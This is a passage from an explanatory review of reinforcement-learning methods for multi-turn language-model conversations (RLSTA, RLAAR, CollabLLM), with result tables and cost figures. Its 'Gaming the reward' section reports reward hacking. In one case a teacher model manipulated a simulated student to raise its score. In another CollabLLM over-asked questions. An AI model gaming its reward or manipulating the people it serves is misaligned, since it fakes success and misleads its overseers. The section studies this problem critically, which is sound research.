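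Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding consistency with a fixed persona may penalize justified changes. A simulated depressed patient who feels slightly better after a good session would score lower under this reward. That matters if the simulated patient is meant for training a therapist model, which needs to learn what makes patients better.

### Why models carry mistakes forward

Ethan's imaginary rescue career persisted because each new reply built on the last. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same tendency in problem solving and calls it contextual inertia. In the paper's example, a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy and supplies the details over several turns. John goes twice a week for six weeks, for two hours at a time, at $125 an hour, which comes to $3,000. Partway through, the model assumes that insurance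 covers 80% of the cost, although the user never mentioned insurance, and it gives a final answer of $600.

They used two kinds of conversation. In one, the user reveals a problem piece by piece, as in Laban and colleagues' experiments. In the other, the user states the whole problem with some wrong details and then corrects them. They had GPT-4o compare the reasoning in each final answer with the reasoning in the reply before it. The two were usually very similar, and about as similar when the final answer was wrong as when it was right. The models apparently followed their earlier reasoning whether it was good or bad.

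GPT-4o also classified wrong final answers by cause and attributed 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading. For GPT-5-mini and o3, the figure was over 70%. But the sample included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time in a single message, which excludes many failures caused by difficulty. The labels also come from reading transcripts. When researchers replaced the earlier replies in similar conversations, scores recovered only about a seventh of the average loss.

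### Using the single-message answer as an anchor

Chen and colleagues' remedy is called reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors, or RLSTA. It keeps only histories after which the model does worse than it would with the same information in one message. The model then writes eight final answers to each history. Each answer's reward is

R = R_v + R_s/8,

where R_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_s measures how natural the answer would be for the original model if it had read the full problem in one message. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model gives to the answer's tokens. A sentence about John's insurance would lower R_s because nothing in the full problem suggests it.

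Dividing R_s by eight ensures that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, at least 1 compared with at most 0.125. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for its group of eight, and less likely if it is below.

RLSTA was compared with plain GRPO, which uses only R_v, and with two offline methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to reproduce the correct single-message answer after each history. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer that answer to its own wrong one. All the training problems were school maths. The scores below are averages over three tests: maths problems given in pieces, coding problems given in pieces, and maths problems with corrections.

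| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | GRPO | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.439 | 0.427 | 0.439 | 0.520 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.540 | 0.581 | 0.489 | 0.659 | 0.676 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.652 | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.731 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.398 | 0.421 | 0.375 | 0.473 | 0.498 |

Plain GRPO beat SFT by 4 to 9 points for every model, and the anchor added another 2 to 5. The anchor worked almost as well on its own, without any check of whether the answer was correct. In that form, it resembles the self-distillation in *Found in Conversation*, which also uses the model's single-message behaviour as the teacher.

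After RLSTA, final answers still resembled earlier replies that were good, but resembled bad ones much less. Accuracy on maths problems given in a single message hardly changed. Qwen3-4B also improved from 0.761 to 0.884 when tested with reasoning on, although it had been trained with reasoning off.

However, RLSTA trains only the last reply. Qwen2.5-3B wrote the histories in advance for all four models, and no reply in training affects a later turn. This is single-turn training on multi-turn histories under the stricter definition of multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which a model continues its own conversations. It teaches a model to deal with a bad history but not to avoid creating one. The tests also don't include a persona, and a character such as Gaston may depend on the inertia that RLSTA weakens.

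### Learning to wait

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did train on complete conversations in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*. Their method, RLAAR, also starts from problems split into pieces, but the model writes every reply and gets a single score of 0 or 1 at the end. When the user has supplied all the pieces, the model gets a 1 for solving the problem. If the user stops early, it gets a 1 only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain".

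The second kind of conversation is included because a model rewarded only for correct answers has no reason to abstain and might as well guess at every turn. The balance between the two kinds needs care, though. If half of the conversations stop early, a model that always abstains earns 0.5 on average, while one that always answers and is right 60% of the time earns 0.3.

A single score at the end makes credit assignment difficult, especially in long conversations that an untrained model almost never gets right. If every attempt fails, the model can't learn anything from the scores. RLAAR therefore begins with problems given in one message and records the average reward. It then splits the problems into two pieces, and adds another piece each time the average reward reaches a set fraction of the one-message average.

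With this training, the measure of how well performance held up in conversation rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and correct abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Chen and colleagues compared RLAAR's published results for Qwen2.5-7B with their own results for RLSTA. The model kept 54.6% of its single-message score without training, 76.4% with RLAAR and 74.4% with RLSTA. RLAAR, which included training on code, was better on code and database queries, while RLSTA was better on maths and commands to other software.

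Abstaining helps when a user hasn't finished explaining a request. It doesn't help when the user gives a complete request and corrects it later, because the model can't predict the correction. It also wouldn't help the algebra tutor, which has its rule from the start.

### Looking a few turns ahead

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask useful questions, by estimating where each possible reply would lead. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for up to w more turns. The reward for reply m, given history h and the user's goal g, is

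MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, f | g)],

where f is the simulated continuation and R* scores the conversation as a whole. R* combines success at the task with a judge's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length.

A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes a program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user did not want. Another possible reply is a question about the user's preferences. A helpfulness judge rates the program higher because it looks complete. A code test gives both replies zero because the program is wrong and the question contains no code. The question scores clearly higher only when the reward includes two or three simulated turns.

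Wu and colleagues tested this more widely on a document-writing task. Rewards with w of 1, 2 or 3 produced better documents and more engaging conversations than any reward for the immediate reply, including one that used the same measures with w = 0. They chose w = 2 to balance the benefit against the added computation.

They also compared training methods on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Document similarity to target | Code tests passed (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
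|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| PPO, continued from SFT | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Online DPO, continued from offline DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

Here SFT trained the model on conversations already selected by the multi-turn reward. Adding PPO then raised scores by 3.3 points on documents and 2.3 on code, but lowered them by half a point on maths. PPO's advantage over SFT was much larger for simulated students and patients, where SFT used unselected lines. The headline gain of 18.5% compares online DPO with prompting, and is 1.8 to 4 points per task.

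Chen and colleagues tested CollabLLM on maths problems given in pieces. It scored 0.433, slightly below the untrained model's 0.443, while RLSTA scored 0.654. The test favours RLSTA because the user supplies every detail without being asked, so CollabLLM, which is trained to ask for missing information, gains nothing by asking.

### Four differences from supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning and SFT usually differ in at least four ways: whose text the model trains on, whether training penalises lapses, how many turns ahead the reward reaches, and what the reward measures. A finding that reinforcement learning beat SFT can therefore mean several things. In Abdulhai and colleagues' comparison of PPO with SFT, nearly all of these changed at once. It is also unclear how many turns ahead their reward reached, because the main text describes generating and scoring full dialogues, whereas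 the appendix describes training the model to write the next line of a given conversation.

Other experiments come closer to changing one thing at a time:

| What changes | Closest comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the history | RLSTA on histories by Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B | Averages differ by 2 points or less |
| Whether the replies are new or fixed | GRPO and DPO on the same kind of histories | GRPO higher by 6 to 17 points |
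| Whether training penalises bad replies | DPO and SFT on the same kind of histories | DPO lower for three of four models |
| How far ahead the reward reaches | CollabLLM with w from 0 to 3 | Looking ahead helps on documents |
| What the reward measures | GRPO with and without the anchor | Anchor adds 2 to 5 points |

The comparisons for reach and for the anchor are the cleanest. In the others, the learning algorithm and its settings changed as well.

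RLSTA's result for histories seems to conflict with *Found in Conversation*, where the largest single gain came from letting the model write its own histories. This may be because the prewritten histories in that study were clean, while RLSTA selects histories that lead the model astray. Practice with mistakes may matter more than whether the model made them itself. But RLSTA's test swapped histories between only two small models, whose mistakes may be similar.

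Penalising a fixed set of bad replies had mixed results. It helped Shea and Yu's chatbot, and in CollabLLM offline DPO did better than SFT on all three tasks. But it mostly hurt in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and KTO made simulated students and patients much less consistent. The model may no longer write the bad replies in a fixed set, in which case making them less likely teaches it little. GRPO and PPO instead penalise replies that the model currently writes.

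Much of the advantage of reinforcement learning in these experiments may therefore come from training on fresh replies. *Found in Conversation* showed that this doesn't require a reward. A reward is more useful when no version of the model already behaves well enough to serve as the teacher, or when it is easier to recognise a good session than to write one.

### Gaming the reward

A model trained on a score learns whatever raises it. BlenderBot talked about its persona because every mention counted as consistent. CollabLLM learned to ask questions but asked them too often. On questions it had not trained on, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the untrained model, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

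A model can also exploit the simulated user it trains with. Abdulhai and colleagues describe earlier work on teaching in which the simulated student was easily persuaded to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. The teacher model could then raise its reward by changing the student instead of improving the lesson. This problem was one reason Abdulhai and colleagues trained simulated people to be more consistent.

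The same could happen to the algebra tutor. Suppose its reward depends on whether a simulated student finishes the lesson satisfied and without being given an answer. If that student never pleads for the answer, the tutor gets no practice at refusing. If the student stops pleading after one refusal, the tutor may learn to refuse only once and do badly with a real teenager who asks five times.

CollabLLM is the only one of these newer methods with a sizeable test on real users. In the study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Participants also rated the conversation every three turns, and between turns 6 and 9 the ratings fell for the untrained model but rose for CollabLLM. Still, one participant complained of having to repeat information,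 which is a failure to use the conversation history.

### What it costs

Abdulhai and colleagues report that, for each role, SFT took about one GPU-hour (half an hour on two GPUs), KTO took about 10, and PPO took 30 to 50, depending on the type of GPU. Much of the hardware for PPO ran the 70-billion-parameter judge. Generating and scoring the original conversations took more computing time than any of the training methods, around 100 to 140 GPU-hours.

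Looking ahead takes more computation because every candidate reply needs its own simulated futures. With three futures of two turns each, scoring one reply per turn in a ten-turn conversation takes 60 extra simulated turns. RLSTA avoids this by training only on last replies, and it needed just 500 or 600 histories per model.

The models trained in these newer experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the same methods would affect the largest models. For small models, the choice between SFT and PPO depends on the task. SFT on ordinary dialogues already reached 0.98 for the chat partner, which leaves little for PPO to improve. The extra expense of PPO is easier to justify for the simulated patient, whose score SFT lowered and PPO raised to 0.904.
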